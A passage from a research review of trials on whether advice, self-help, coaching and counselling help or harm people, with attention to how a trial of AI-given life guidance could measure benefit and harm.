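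*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial designed to measure this. It covered 235 local job markets in France and nearly 30,000 educated young people who had not found stable work. The researchers randomly assigned each area a share of job seekers to be offered intensive counselling: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. They then randomly chose who in each area would get the offer. Private agencies did the counselling and could earn up to €2,100 for each person they placed in lasting work.

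J-PAL's summary of the trial reports two comparisons. After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same area who were not. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have one than people in areas where nobody was offered counselling. So the programme raised the likelihood of a long-term job by only about 0.4 points for those offered counselling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By twelve months the 2.5-point advantage had disappeared.

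If a town has 100 of these job seekers and the agency contacts 50, an ordinary trial would show a gain of 50 × 2.5%, or 1.25 jobs. Compared with job seekers in areas without counselling, the 50 who got the offer gained 50 × 0.4%, or 0.2 jobs, while the other 50 lost 50 × 2.1%, or about 1.05. On these figures, slightly fewer of the town's young job seekers end up in long-term jobs than if the agency had contacted nobody. The estimates are too uncertain to show a real loss, and Crépon and colleagues concluded only that the programme had very little net benefit.

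Low take-up contributed to this result. Only 35% of the people offered counselling enrolled, and the rest faced stronger competition without help. Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In the most competitive markets, people with no offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than similar people in areas without the programme.

Advice that helps someone win a contest is therefore worth less to society than to the person who gets it, and its value falls as more people use it. If every applicant has a chatbot polish their cover letter, nobody gains much of an advantage. Advice that sends people to jobs that employers are struggling to fill, as the Edinburgh website tried to do, may cause less displacement, though that trial was too small to measure it. Most advice on sleep, moods or marriage doesn't have this problem, because one couple's reconciliation doesn't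 make another couple's less likely.

### Career counselling and coaching

Career counselling aims to help people choose a direction, and success at that is harder to measure than whether they find a job. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Susan Whiston and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.35 across 57 studies, with better results when a counsellor gave support. The average effect is similar to that of unguided self-help for depression compared with usual care.

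Studies of career counselling mostly measure how certain people feel about their choice and how confident they are about making such decisions, but people can feel certain about a career they will hate. To know whether counselling improves working lives, researchers would have to ask the same people years later whether they like their jobs, and few have.

Coaching, in which a coach helps someone set goals and work towards them, has larger measured effects. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, Tim Theeboom and colleagues found effects ranging from 0.43 for coping to 0.74 for managing one's own progress towards goals. De Haan and Nilsson (2023) included only randomised trials and still found an average effect of 0.59.

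Coaching may help less in everyday life than in these trials, for two reasons. Many trials compared coaching with a waiting list or with nothing, which tends to produce large effects. Most outcomes were also the participants' own ratings. People who have spent weeks discussing their goals with a friendly coach will probably say they have become better at pursuing them, whether or not a colleague would notice any difference.

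### Advice for couples and parents

OurRelationship is an online programme for unhappy couples, and one of the closest things to relationship advice that researchers have tested properly. Each couple picks one or two problems to work on, such as money or a lack of affection. At first the partners work mostly separately, learning how their differences, hidden feelings, outside stress and habits of arguing keep the problem going. Then they discuss what they have learned and agree on changes. The programme takes about eight hours, with a few short calls from a staff member.

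Doss and colleagues (2016) tested the programme with 300 couples, half of them on a waiting list. Relationship satisfaction rose by 0.69 standard deviations more in couples who used the programme, and most couples finished it. People who started out depressed or anxious also became less so. The gains were still there a year later, but by then the couples on the waiting list could use the programme too, so there was no control group left.

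Building Strong Families had a very different result. This US government project offered relationship classes to unmarried couples who were expecting or had just had a baby. The classes taught couples to communicate, handle conflict and build trust, and a coordinator could refer them to other services. The trial randomly assigned half of about 5,100 couples in eight places to a control group that could not use the programme.

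Fifteen months later, the programme had not improved relationships overall or made couples more likely to stay together. In Baltimore it seemed to make things worse, as 59% of couples offered the programme were still together, compared with 70% of the control group. In Oklahoma City it had some benefits. After three years, across all the sites, 57% of couples offered the programme were still together, compared with 60% of the control group.

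Several things could explain why one programme worked and the other didn't. OurRelationship couples had sought help with a problem, while many Building Strong Families couples were fairly happy when they joined and had less room to improve. OurRelationship's eight-hour course is also easier to finish than months of evening classes with a new baby, and only 55% of couples offered the Building Strong Families classes attended any. The OurRelationship result may also be inflated, because only that trial compared couples with others on a waiting list.

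Staying together is also not always a good outcome. Some of the couples who separated may have been right to, and a class that teaches people what a good relationship looks like could help them decide sooner. The trial also found that relationship quality did not improve, which is a clearer disappointment.

In self-directed parenting programmes, parents work on their own through a book, videos or a website that teaches them to praise good behaviour, give clear instructions and respond calmly and consistently to bad behaviour. Tarver and colleagues (2014) pooled 11 randomised trials of such programmes for children with behaviour problems. The effect size based on parents' ratings was 1.01, which is larger than that of most therapies for depression. When researchers observed the children, they found no clear benefit.

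Parents may report improvement because they know they have done the programme and, after weeks of effort, want to believe it worked. They may also have become calmer, so that the same tantrum bothers them less, which would be a real benefit to the parent rather than the child. Or the children may have improved in ways that a short observation by a stranger missed. The same meta-analysis found that parents rated self-directed programmes about as highly as therapist-led ones, but this can't show which explanation is right because both sets of ratings came from parents.

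### Tossing a coin over a major decision

None of these trials tested advice on whether to leave a job or a partner, because researchers can't order people to quit or divorce. The economist Steven Levitt got around this problem in *Heads or Tails* (2020) by using a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. They chose from a list of questions, such as "Should I quit my job?", and said how likely they were to make the change. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving things alone for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

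The website recorded 22,511 usable coin tosses in about a year, and many people followed the result. After two months, people who got heads were 25 percentage points more likely to have made a change than people who got tails. For important decisions, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or having a child, the difference was 11 points.

People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months, on a ten-point scale, than people who did not. That comparison is misleading, because the two groups differed in other ways. Those who changed were younger and less likely to be married, for example, and they may also have had better options. The coin solves this problem because it landed at random. If the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did, then

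effect of making the change = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Among people facing important decisions, those who got heads were about 0.24 points happier at six months than those who got tails. The coin changed the choices of only about 11% of people, so those people must account for the whole gap, which implies an effect of about 2.15 points each (0.24 / 0.112). The table shows Levitt's results for important decisions, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

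| | After two months | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share who changed after heads | 11.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Happiness gap between people who changed and people who did not | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| Estimated effect of changing because of the coin | 0.55 (−0.4 to 1.5) | 2.15 (0.9 to 3.4) |

For less important decisions, such as dyeing one's hair, there was no clear effect on happiness. The six-month result for important decisions is surprising because people who are torn should do about equally well either way. Levitt attributes it to people being too cautious about major changes. The delay makes some sense, since a break-up usually makes people unhappy before it makes them better off, but the estimates are imprecise, so chance could also explain part of the difference between two and six months.

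The results for single questions are even less certain. The estimated effect of quitting a job was 5.2 points, which is hard to believe on a ten-point scale, and its confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7. The estimated effect of breaking up was 2.7 points. The estimate was zero for going back to school and slightly negative for having a child, but both estimates could be off by more than two points in either direction.

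Most participants came through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, which Levitt co-created. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to consider letting a coin decide whether they stayed with their partner. The result also applies only to people whose choice the coin changed, which excludes happily married people and those who had already made up their minds.

Levitt had six-month results for only 2,874 of the 8,026 tosses about important decisions, partly because the study ended before some surveys were due. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who could answer questions about them, so Levitt could check who was missing. In an earlier version of *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) reports that about 86% of participants answered the two-month survey when the friend said they had obeyed the coin, compared with 80% when the friend said they had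 not. Happy people were also more likely to respond, but this was about equally true after heads and tails, so it should not have distorted the main result much. The check covers only participants with a friend willing to answer, and these participants were probably the most committed.

People who have left a partner have good reason to tell themselves that they are happier, so their self-reports may be biased. Friends also rated people who made a change as happier, which is reassuring, but there were too few of these ratings to repeat the coin-toss calculation with any precision.

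The calculation also assumes that the coin affects happiness only through the decision people make, and small violations of this assumption matter. Because the formula divides by 0.112, it multiplies any direct effect of the coin on happiness by about nine. If getting heads made everyone slightly more hopeful, and so raised their reported happiness by 0.05 points, that would add about 0.45 points to the estimated benefit of changing.

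Levitt called the results "merely suggestive", but they are still the best experimental evidence on a question people often ask their friends, and now chatbots. When someone has long been evenly split over leaving a job or a relationship, an adviser who leans towards leaving may do them more good than one who recommends waiting. The results are much less useful to an adviser who can't tell whether the person is evenly split, because only people who already had serious doubts tossed the coin.

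## What harm do lay help and self-help do?

Some people feel worse at the end of a self-help programme than at the start. Researchers call this deterioration if the change in a person's score is too large to be measurement error. Deterioration doesn't show that the programme did harm, because the person might have lost a job or relapsed anyway. Harm caused by the help itself is called an iatrogenic effect, and researchers need a control group to detect it.

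Etzelmueller, Heber and colleagues (2024), in *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service*, followed people who used online programmes for depression and stress through a German health insurer. Of the 289 who filled in the depression questionnaire again at the end, 11 (3.8%) had deteriorated. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the programmes raised or lowered the risk of deterioration. That depends on whether more or less than 3.8% of similar people would have got worse without help.

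### How often people get worse

Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, had control groups to compare with. They used the 13 trials of unguided programmes for depression described earlier, with data on 3,805 people. By the end, 5.8% of those offered a programme had deteriorated, compared with 9.1% of those in the control groups. The odds ratio is

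(5.8 / 94.2) / (9.1 / 90.9) = 0.62

The programmes prevented about 3 cases of deterioration for every 100 people offered them. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.46 to 0.83) corresponds to about 1 to 5 cases prevented per 100 people.

This is a net figure, so it would be the same if the programmes made 2 people in 100 worse and protected 5 others. A trial can't show which of the people who deteriorated would have been fine without the programme. Age, sex, education and severity of depression made no clear difference to the risk of getting worse. The researchers could not check whether the risk was higher for people with several past episodes of depression.

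A bigger worry is that 28% of those offered a programme gave no depression score at the end, compared with 22% of the control groups. The analysis assumed that these people had fared like similar people who gave scores, but some may have stopped answering because they were getting worse. In the programme groups, 6.1% of those who gave a score had deteriorated. If 17% of those who gave no score had deteriorated, the overall rate would be about 9.1% (0.72 × 6.1% + 0.28 × 17%), and the programmes' advantage would disappear.

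Other trials have found similar gaps. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, 7.9% of people given a phone app were clearly more depressed after eight weeks, compared with 13% of the control group. The rates were almost equal at a later follow-up. In *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program*, the figures were 13% with the programme and 22% on the waiting list. If being on a waiting list holds people back, that explains some of the gap in this trial.

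Many trials don't report deterioration. Only three of the depression studies in *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* gave deterioration rates. The available evidence still suggests that self-help for depression prevents more deterioration than it causes, but the reverse seems to have been true of some other kinds of well-meant help.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

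This study began in Massachusetts in 1939 and aimed to keep boys out of trouble. The researchers paired boys who were alike in age, background and temperament, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. A counsellor visited the chosen boy's family about twice a month, for an average of five years. Many of the chosen boys also got tutoring, medical care or trips to summer camp.

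Joan McCord (1978) traced the men 30 years after the programme ended, starting from 253 in each group. Two-thirds of the men who had received help said it had done them good. But the treatment group was as likely as the control group to have a criminal conviction, and its members with a record were more likely than the control group's to have offended again (78% compared with 67%). The treatment group also showed more signs of alcoholism, had more stress-related illness and tended to die younger.

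McCord compared the groups on dozens of outcomes, so chance could explain some of these differences. Welsh and colleagues (2019) checked again after most of the men had died and found no difference in how long the two groups had lived. The study is strong evidence that five years of friendly attention failed to prevent crime, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

McCord suggested that the boys had come to depend on their counsellors and felt let down when the visits stopped, or that they may have learned to see themselves as people who needed help.

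### Groups of troubled teenagers

Another possible explanation is that the boys were a bad influence on one another at summer camp. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) looked at the pairs in which the boy who received help had gone to camp more than once. When only one boy in such a pair turned out badly, it was about ten times as likely to be the one who had gone to camp. But the choice of who went was not random, and the counsellors may have sent boys who were already in trouble.

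The same paper describes an experiment with 119 young people aged 11 to 14 who were at risk of behaviour problems. Some met for 12 weeks in small groups, where an adult taught them to set goals and control their behaviour. In other families, only the parents attended a group, or the family got materials to use at home. A year later, those who had been in the teenage groups smoked more, and their teachers reported more bad behaviour. Both differences remained after three years.

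The researchers called the likely mechanism "deviancy training". When a teenager boasts about breaking rules, the others laugh and pay attention, which rewards the boasting. An adult who keeps the session on track may still miss what happens in the corridor afterwards.

It is unclear how often group treatment makes antisocial young people worse. Weiss and colleagues (2005) reviewed trials of treatment for these young people and found little sign that treating them in groups generally has this effect. The risk probably depends on how well adults supervise the group and how many of its members are already in trouble.

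### Talking about a trauma straight away

In the 1980s and 1990s, helpers often offered survivors of accidents or disasters a single "debriefing" session within days to try to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. The survivors described what had happened and how they had felt, and the helper explained which reactions were normal.

Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) followed up a trial that had randomly offered an hour of debriefing to some people in hospital after a road accident. Three years later, the people offered debriefing had more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more fear of travelling as a passenger than those who weren't. Among people who were highly distressed by memories of the accident at the start, those who had the session were still distressed, while the others had recovered. Only 61 of the original 106 people took part in this follow-up, so the result is uncertain.

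Bisson and colleagues (1997) found a similar result in burn patients. After 13 months, 26% of those who had been debriefed had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of those who had not. But the debriefed patients happened to have worse burns to begin with. A Cochrane review of 15 trials (Rose and colleagues, 2002) concluded that a single debriefing session neither prevented the disorder nor reduced distress, and recommended ending compulsory debriefing.

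Debriefing may stir trauma survivors up just as they are starting to calm down, because it has them describe the event in detail. Sijbrandij and colleagues (2006) tested this with 236 survivors, comparing a session about emotions, a session of information and no session. After six months the three groups did not differ. But among people who had been very agitated at the start, those who had the session about emotions had more symptoms after six weeks than those who had no session. Debriefing may also lead people to see ordinary distress as a sign of illness, or to talk less with their friends.

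Supporters of debriefing object that its inventors designed it for groups of emergency workers, as one part of a longer programme. The trials mostly tested it on individual victims, so they provide little evidence about its original use. The trials are relevant to lay help because a friend or volunteer might also assume that it is always good to get someone talking.

### Exercises that backfire for some people

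Traditional cognitive workbooks may be a bad match for people who ruminate, or keep going over their problems. Haeffel (2010) gave 72 first-year students at risk of depression one of three workbooks. The traditional one taught them to argue with negative thoughts, as *Feeling Good* does. Another taught cognitive skills in a less traditional way, and the third taught study skills. Among students who ruminated a lot and had been under stress, those who used the traditional workbook had more symptoms of depression afterward than those who used the others, and the difference lasted at least four months.

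Haeffel had predicted this result. A person who ruminates may write down a negative thought and get stuck on it, and with a workbook, no one is there to notice. But the study divided 72 students among three workbooks, so very few in each group can have been both stressed and prone to rumination. It would make sense to warn such people off *Feeling Good* only if a much larger trial had the same result.

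Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009) tested a simpler kind of exercise that many popular books recommend. Students wrote down their thoughts for four minutes, and some of them also repeated "I am a lovable person" to themselves whenever they heard a bell. Repeating the phrase seemed to improve the mood of students with high self-esteem. Students with low self-esteem who repeated it scored about 10 out of 35 on a measure of mood, compared with about 17 for those who didn't. The researchers proposed that people who don't believe such a statement think of reasons why it is false.

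However, Flynn and Bordieri (2020) could not replicate the finding. The original experiment measured mood only immediately afterwards, so it did not show lasting harm.

### Mental health lessons for whole schools

The largest trials to find signs of harm are recent ones in schools, where whole classes take part whether or not the pupils have a problem. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports on MYRIAD, a trial with 8,376 pupils aged 11 to 14 in 84 British schools. Half of the schools taught ten lessons of mindfulness, which trains people to notice their thoughts and feelings with curiosity and kindness. The others kept their usual lessons on emotions and relationships.

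After a year, the two groups' average scores for risk of depression differed by only 0.005 standard deviations. Pupils who had learned mindfulness did slightly worse on five of the 28 secondary outcomes, including hyperactivity and symptoms of panic. These differences were tiny, such as 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for hyperactivity.

*School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* reports that pupils already at risk of mental health problems ended up with slightly worse scores for depression and well-being, although the differences were too small to matter clinically. Mindfulness lessons ask pupils to notice unpleasant feelings, which may be hard on those who have many of them. *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Jones, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that these effects had disappeared after two years. But because of the pandemic, the researchers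 could follow up only 42% of pupils in the larger of the trial's two cohorts.

A programme called WISE Teens had larger negative effects. Its eight sessions taught skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who struggle to control strong emotions. *Investigating the efficacy of a Dialectical behaviour therapy-based universal intervention* (2023) compared 563 pupils in the programme with 508 who had their usual classes. Straight afterwards, the WISE Teens pupils were worse off by 0.22 standard deviations on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. Most of the differences had gone by the follow-up, but these pupils still reported poorer relationships with their parents. The study did not assign pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

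In the randomised AWARE trial in England, harm appeared only at the later follow-up. *Effectiveness of school mental health awareness interventions* (Deighton, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) reports on two programmes tested with 12,166 pupils aged 13 to 14 in 153 schools. One used role play to improve pupils' understanding of mental health. In the other, teachers explained common mental disorders and where to find help. Three to six months after the teacher-led lessons began, pupils were more willing to seek help. But 9 to 12 months after the lessons ended, both programmes had increased emotional difficulties compared with usual practice. The researchers recommended that English secondary schools not use either programme for now.

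### How worrying are the school results?

Guzman‐Holst, Streckfuss Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Scoping review*, looked at 112 school programmes based on cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness. Ten had at least one negative outcome. Among the 15 highest-quality studies, a third found at least one.

Bonell, Rose‐Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding erroneous decisions*, argue that this is roughly what chance would produce, and that schools might drop useful programmes because of weak evidence. Some of these researchers have a stake in the question, because Kuyken and Greenberg worked on MYRIAD and Deighton led AWARE.

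It is true that counting studies with a negative outcome exaggerates the danger, because large trials measure so many things. If a programme has no effect, each statistical test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly suggesting harm. In a study with 16 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is

1 − 0.975¹⁶ ≈ 0.33

That is the same as the share of high-quality studies with a negative outcome. MYRIAD ran 62 tests across its two main follow-ups. By chance alone, we would expect about 1.5 results to suggest harm and 1.5 to suggest benefit. Six suggested harm, counting hyperactivity twice because it was worse at both follow-ups, and none suggested benefit. That looks like more than chance, but many of the outcomes overlap, so false results would tend to occur together.

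In their reply, *Clarifying the evidence and our position on universal school‐based mental health interventions*, Andrews and Foulkes (2026) say they have claimed only that lessons borrowed from therapy may cause harm. They cite a newer review by Yao and colleagues, which found potential harm in 29% of studies of school programmes. They also argue that the average benefit is too small and uncertain to justify the risk, and that schools would do better to help the pupils who want or need help.

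The two sides agree that mental health awareness lessons could plausibly backfire. Pupils might learn to interpret ordinary unhappiness as a disorder, then avoid things that make them anxious and become more anxious as a result. Or they might only become more willing to report feelings they already had, which would worsen questionnaire scores without any real harm. But a change in reporting can't explain every programme that backfires. *Improving school climate to improve child and adolescent mental health* mentions Scared Straight, an American programme that tried to deter young offenders from crime by showing them life in a high-security prison. It increased reoffending.

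### Harms that symptom scores miss

A self-help programme can reduce a person's depression and still make them feel ashamed or under pressure. Researchers have to ask about such effects to find them. *Treatment Without Cost?* (Baumeister, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers did ask, with 303 German patients with depression. Half got an unguided online programme with 12 weekly modules. It reduced depression by 0.30 standard deviations more than a waiting list did, but many users also had complaints.

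| What users reported at the end | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| The programme took too much time or put too much pressure on them to perform | 49% |
| It did not deal with their personal problems well enough | 42% |
| It pressed them to do things they didn't really want to do | 25% |
| They feared they had done exercises wrongly and got worse as a result | 15% |
| It made them feel to blame for their problems | 9% |
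| They felt labelled as mentally ill | 9% |
| It taught them harmful behaviour, such as saying no too often | 8% |
| They were embarrassed about having used it | 4% |
| It had damaged their relationships with family or friends | 3% |

People who reported more negative effects did not improve any less. The questionnaire did not measure how much each problem bothered them, so the 49% may include people who were mildly annoyed by the length of the modules. Only the programme group received it, and about 30% of them did not complete the final survey. People who gave up because they felt pressured or ashamed would be missing from the table.

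Rates also depend on how researchers ask. In this trial, 68% agreed with at least one item in the part of the questionnaire that included time pressure and neglected personal problems. Baumeister and colleagues cite an earlier study of an online programme in which 8% described a negative effect in their own words. A list may remind people of minor problems they had forgotten, or it may lead them to agree with complaints they would not have thought of.

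Self-blame is a particular risk when people work alone, because someone who fails with a book that promises success may think it is their own fault. In a small experiment by Matson and Ollendick (1977), mothers used the bestseller *Toilet Training in Less Than a Day*. Four of the five mothers supervised by a therapist succeeded, but only one of the five who used the book alone did. Failed attempts were associated with more bad behaviour by the children and more friction between mother and child. A study of ten families is very weak evidence, but few researchers have looked at what happens to people after a self-help book doesn't work for them.

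There is even less evidence on dependence. Someone who asks a helper about every decision may become less confident in their own judgement, as McCord suspected had happened to the boys in Massachusetts. Most trials can't detect this, because they measure how people are doing while the help is available or soon after it ends. A better test would compare how the helped and control groups handle a new problem a year later, without a helper.

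Self-help could also delay treatment if people with a serious illness spend months on a book before seeing a doctor. Baumeister and colleagues found some evidence against this. Of the 63 users who thought the question applied to them, 60% said the programme had made them more willing to see a therapist. But these patients had already been in contact with medical services, and people who say they are willing may not make an appointment. Trials that recruit through clinics leave out the people most at risk from delay, who have never told a professional about their symptoms.

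### Rare and severe events

Trials of a few hundred people can't show whether self-help or lay counselling ever leads to a suicide. If 1% of a programme's users attempted suicide, a trial of 300 users would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of recording no attempts. So a trial of that size with no attempts is still compatible with a rate of almost 1 in 100, which would be alarming.

Showing that a programme makes a rare event more common is harder still. If 1 person in 1,000 attempts suicide during the study period without the programme, and the programme doubles that, researchers need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 47,000 is almost three times the number of people in the 92 self-help trials that Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues pooled, combined. To detect a doubling of an event that happens to 1 person in 10,000, researchers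 would need about 470,000 people. Yet if a million people used a programme that raised the risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it would harm 100 of them.

Researchers often measure suicidal thoughts instead, because they are far more common. In the phone app trial, 22.7% of the app group and 24.4% of the control group reported them. The app's true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 6, and fewer than half of the app group answered. MYRIAD's results are more precise because the trial was larger. After a year, 11.6% of pupils in the mindfulness schools reported self-harm, compared with 11.9% in the others, and 24.2% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 22.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But suicidal thoughts are an imperfect guide to deaths, since most people who think about suicide never attempt it.

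Like the lay counselling trials, self-help trials tend to exclude the people at highest risk. Baumeister and colleagues turned away people who were suicidal, psychotic or dependent on alcohol or drugs. Guzman‐Holst and colleagues found specific adverse events, such as a hospital stay, reported for only three of the 112 programmes they reviewed. None of those events was linked to the programme, but for most of the other programmes it is impossible to tell whether nothing happened or nobody recorded it.

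A single case can be convincing evidence of harm when the cause is obvious. In 2009, heat killed three people who took part in a sweat-lodge ceremony at a retreat in Arizona run by the self-help author James Arthur Ray, and a jury later convicted Ray of negligent homicide. A single suicide is weaker evidence, because some users of any popular book or service will die by suicide whether or not it affected them. To find out whether a book or service raises the risk, researchers would have to link records of who used it to records of deaths and hospital admissions, and compare those users with similar people who didn't use it. People who seek help are often in worse trouble than people who don't, so even with a very large comparison, researchers could mistake users' existing risk for harm from the help.

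## Which outcomes show that advice helped, and which mislead?

Researchers can only find the benefits and harms they measure. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his job, likes the answer and resigns. He feels calmer a month later, and after a year he earns less but sees more of his children. Whether researchers conclude that the advice helped him depends on what they ask and when.

### Symptom questionnaires

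Most of the self-help and counselling trials measured symptoms. Two of the most common questionnaires are the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as trouble sleeping or feeling hopeless. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The GAD-7 covers seven anxiety symptoms in the same way, for a total of 0 to 21.

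Symptom questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which measures depression, are quick to fill in and make trials easier to compare, but they miss much of what people ask chatbots about. Someone who has fallen out with a sister may score 3 both before and after they make up.

Scores also move a little when nothing has changed, because people answer the same question differently on different days. The reliable change index compares a person's change with the size of this measurement error:

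RC = (x2 − x1) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

Here x1 and x2 are the first and second scores, SD is the standard deviation of people's scores at the start, and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if there were no measurement error. The error in a single score has a standard deviation of SD × √(1 − r). The formula contains a 2 because the difference between two scores includes the errors in both. If nobody's true level changed, RC would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 for only about 5% of people.

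*Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a small trial, used a reliability of 0.92 for the GAD-7 and arrived at a threshold of 3.70 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 4.7. For someone whose score falls from 14 to 9,

RC = (9 − 14) / (4.7 × √(2 × 0.08)) = −5 / 1.88 ≈ −2.7

This is a reliable improvement. A fall from 14 to 11 gives −1.6, which could be measurement error.

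A reliable change is real, but the help may not have caused it. In the same trial, 50% of the treated group improved reliably on another depression questionnaire, and so did 30% of the control group. One person in each group got reliably worse.

The threshold also differs between studies, because samples have different standard deviations and researchers use different figures for reliability. For the PHQ-9, it was 6 points in *Cognitive behaviour treatment of co-occurring depression and generalised anxiety*, 3.97 in *A Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Internet-Delivered Intervention for Depressive Symptoms* and 3.45 in *What Next After MBSR/MBCT?*. Someone who improved by 4 points would count as a success in the last two studies but not in the first.

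*How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* points out that nobody who starts below 6 on the PHQ-9 can improve by 6 points. They can still get worse by that much. In a trial of AI life guidance, where many people start with few symptoms and so have low scores, reliable deterioration could therefore outnumber reliable improvement even if the guidance had no effect, and only a comparison with the control group would show this.

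Some services instead count how many people cross a clinical cut-off. The version described in the same paper counts a patient who goes from 9 to 8 on the PHQ-9 as a success, but not one who goes from 20 to 10.

### The smallest change that matters to patients

A change can be larger than measurement error and still too small to matter to patients. Researchers call the smallest change that patients notice and value the minimum clinically important difference. Kounali, Button and colleagues (2022) estimated it in *How much change is enough?* by interviewing 400 British primary care patients four times, two weeks apart. At each interview, the patients filled in the questionnaires and said whether they felt better, the same or worse than last time.

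Among moderately ill patients who felt better, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 21% on average and GAD-7 scores by 27%. A fall of about 2 points on either scale best separated patients who felt better from those who felt the same.

That is much less than the 6 points some services require for reliable change, because the 6-point threshold is meant to rule out measurement error. Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls by 3 points may well feel better, but a researcher who sees only the scores can't be sure the change is real. Measurement error affects the average of several hundred people much less, since their errors mostly cancel out.

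The 2-point threshold is only a rough guide. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* reports a similar figure, but on the PHQ-9 that figure did not match patients' own reports 28% of the time. The threshold works worst for people with few symptoms. Kounali and colleagues found that, among those who said they felt better, only 35% had improved by more than the threshold.

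It is also a mistake to apply the threshold to the difference between two groups' average improvements. Suppose half of a control group improves by at least 2 points, and individual changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.5. A programme that adds 1.5 points to everyone's improvement raises that share to Φ(1.5 / 4.5), or about 63%. Although the average benefit is below the 2-point threshold, about 13 more people in every 100 improve by an amount they would probably notice.

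### Well-being, daily life and personal goals

Well-being scales suit people who aren't ill. The WHO-5 covers five good experiences over the past two weeks, such as feeling cheerful and waking up rested. Researchers usually measure life satisfaction with a single question, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. A fairly happy person can still score higher on both measures, but so many things affect the scores that solving one problem may barely change them.

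Measures of daily functioning cover how well people manage work, housework and social life, and their results can differ from those of symptom scales. For example, the self-help book for refugees in Jakarta reduced distress much more than it improved functioning. For someone who asks how to cope with a new baby and a full-time job, functioning may matter more than distress.

NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies manual* (2018) lists outcome measures by type of problem. A trial of life guidance could do the same for work, relationships and health habits. Alternatively, participants could write down what they want to change, such as "speak to my father again", and later rate their progress.

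Progress toward personal goals suits life guidance better as a measure than any standard scale, but it is easily distorted. People may choose goals they were about to reach anyway. An adviser may also persuade someone that a goal is a bad one, and that person would then report no progress even if the advice was very useful. Researchers can reduce these problems by recording the goals before assigning people to groups, and by asking people later whether they still want them. Someone who doesn't know which group a person was in could also rate progress from a written account.

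### Regret, behaviour and relationships

Regret can mislead as a measure of whether advice on a decision helped. Questionnaires measure it by asking people whether their choice was right and whether they would make it again. But people may regret a good decision that turned out badly through bad luck, and those who can't undo a choice have a reason to talk themselves into liking it.

It also matters which decision a regret measure covers. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI system every day for five days. The study measured "decision regret" about telling the AI personal things, so this measure doesn't show whether anyone regretted what they did about a relationship.

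Observed behaviour, such as finding a job or paying off a debt, is harder to bias than people's own reports. In the trials of self-directed parenting programmes, parents saw a clear improvement in the children but observers did not. But a change in behaviour isn't always a benefit, because a new job may be worse than the old one.

Trials that measure behaviour also have to be large. Researchers need about 1,530 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share who find work. All of these people must be looking for work, so a trial that accepts people with any kind of personal problem would need a different measure for each kind.

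Few symptom scales include questions about friends, although help that improves someone's mood might also lead them to confide in people less. In one study from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. Preferences don't show whether people are lonelier or see their friends less, so trials should also measure both.

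Advice about a relationship also affects the other person, who didn't ask for it. If a user feels better after taking a harder line with her husband, her scores will improve even if his get worse, so researchers would have to ask both of them.

### Following advice and benefiting from it

Whether people follow advice shows how much influence an adviser has, but not whether that influence is good. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier report on the British AI trial described at the start. At the follow-up, 76% of participants who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 60% of those who had only chatted about hobbies.

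Compared with people who didn't follow the advice, those who did rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale, for making them feel better. The gap was just as large among people who had talked about hobbies, so it doesn't show that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may already have been ready to make changes, or they may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Nobody checked whether they had done what they reported.

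Asking whether people followed the advice still helps to explain a disappointing result. If few did, the adviser failed to persuade them, but if most did and their lives didn't improve, better persuasion wouldn't help.

### Why approval misleads

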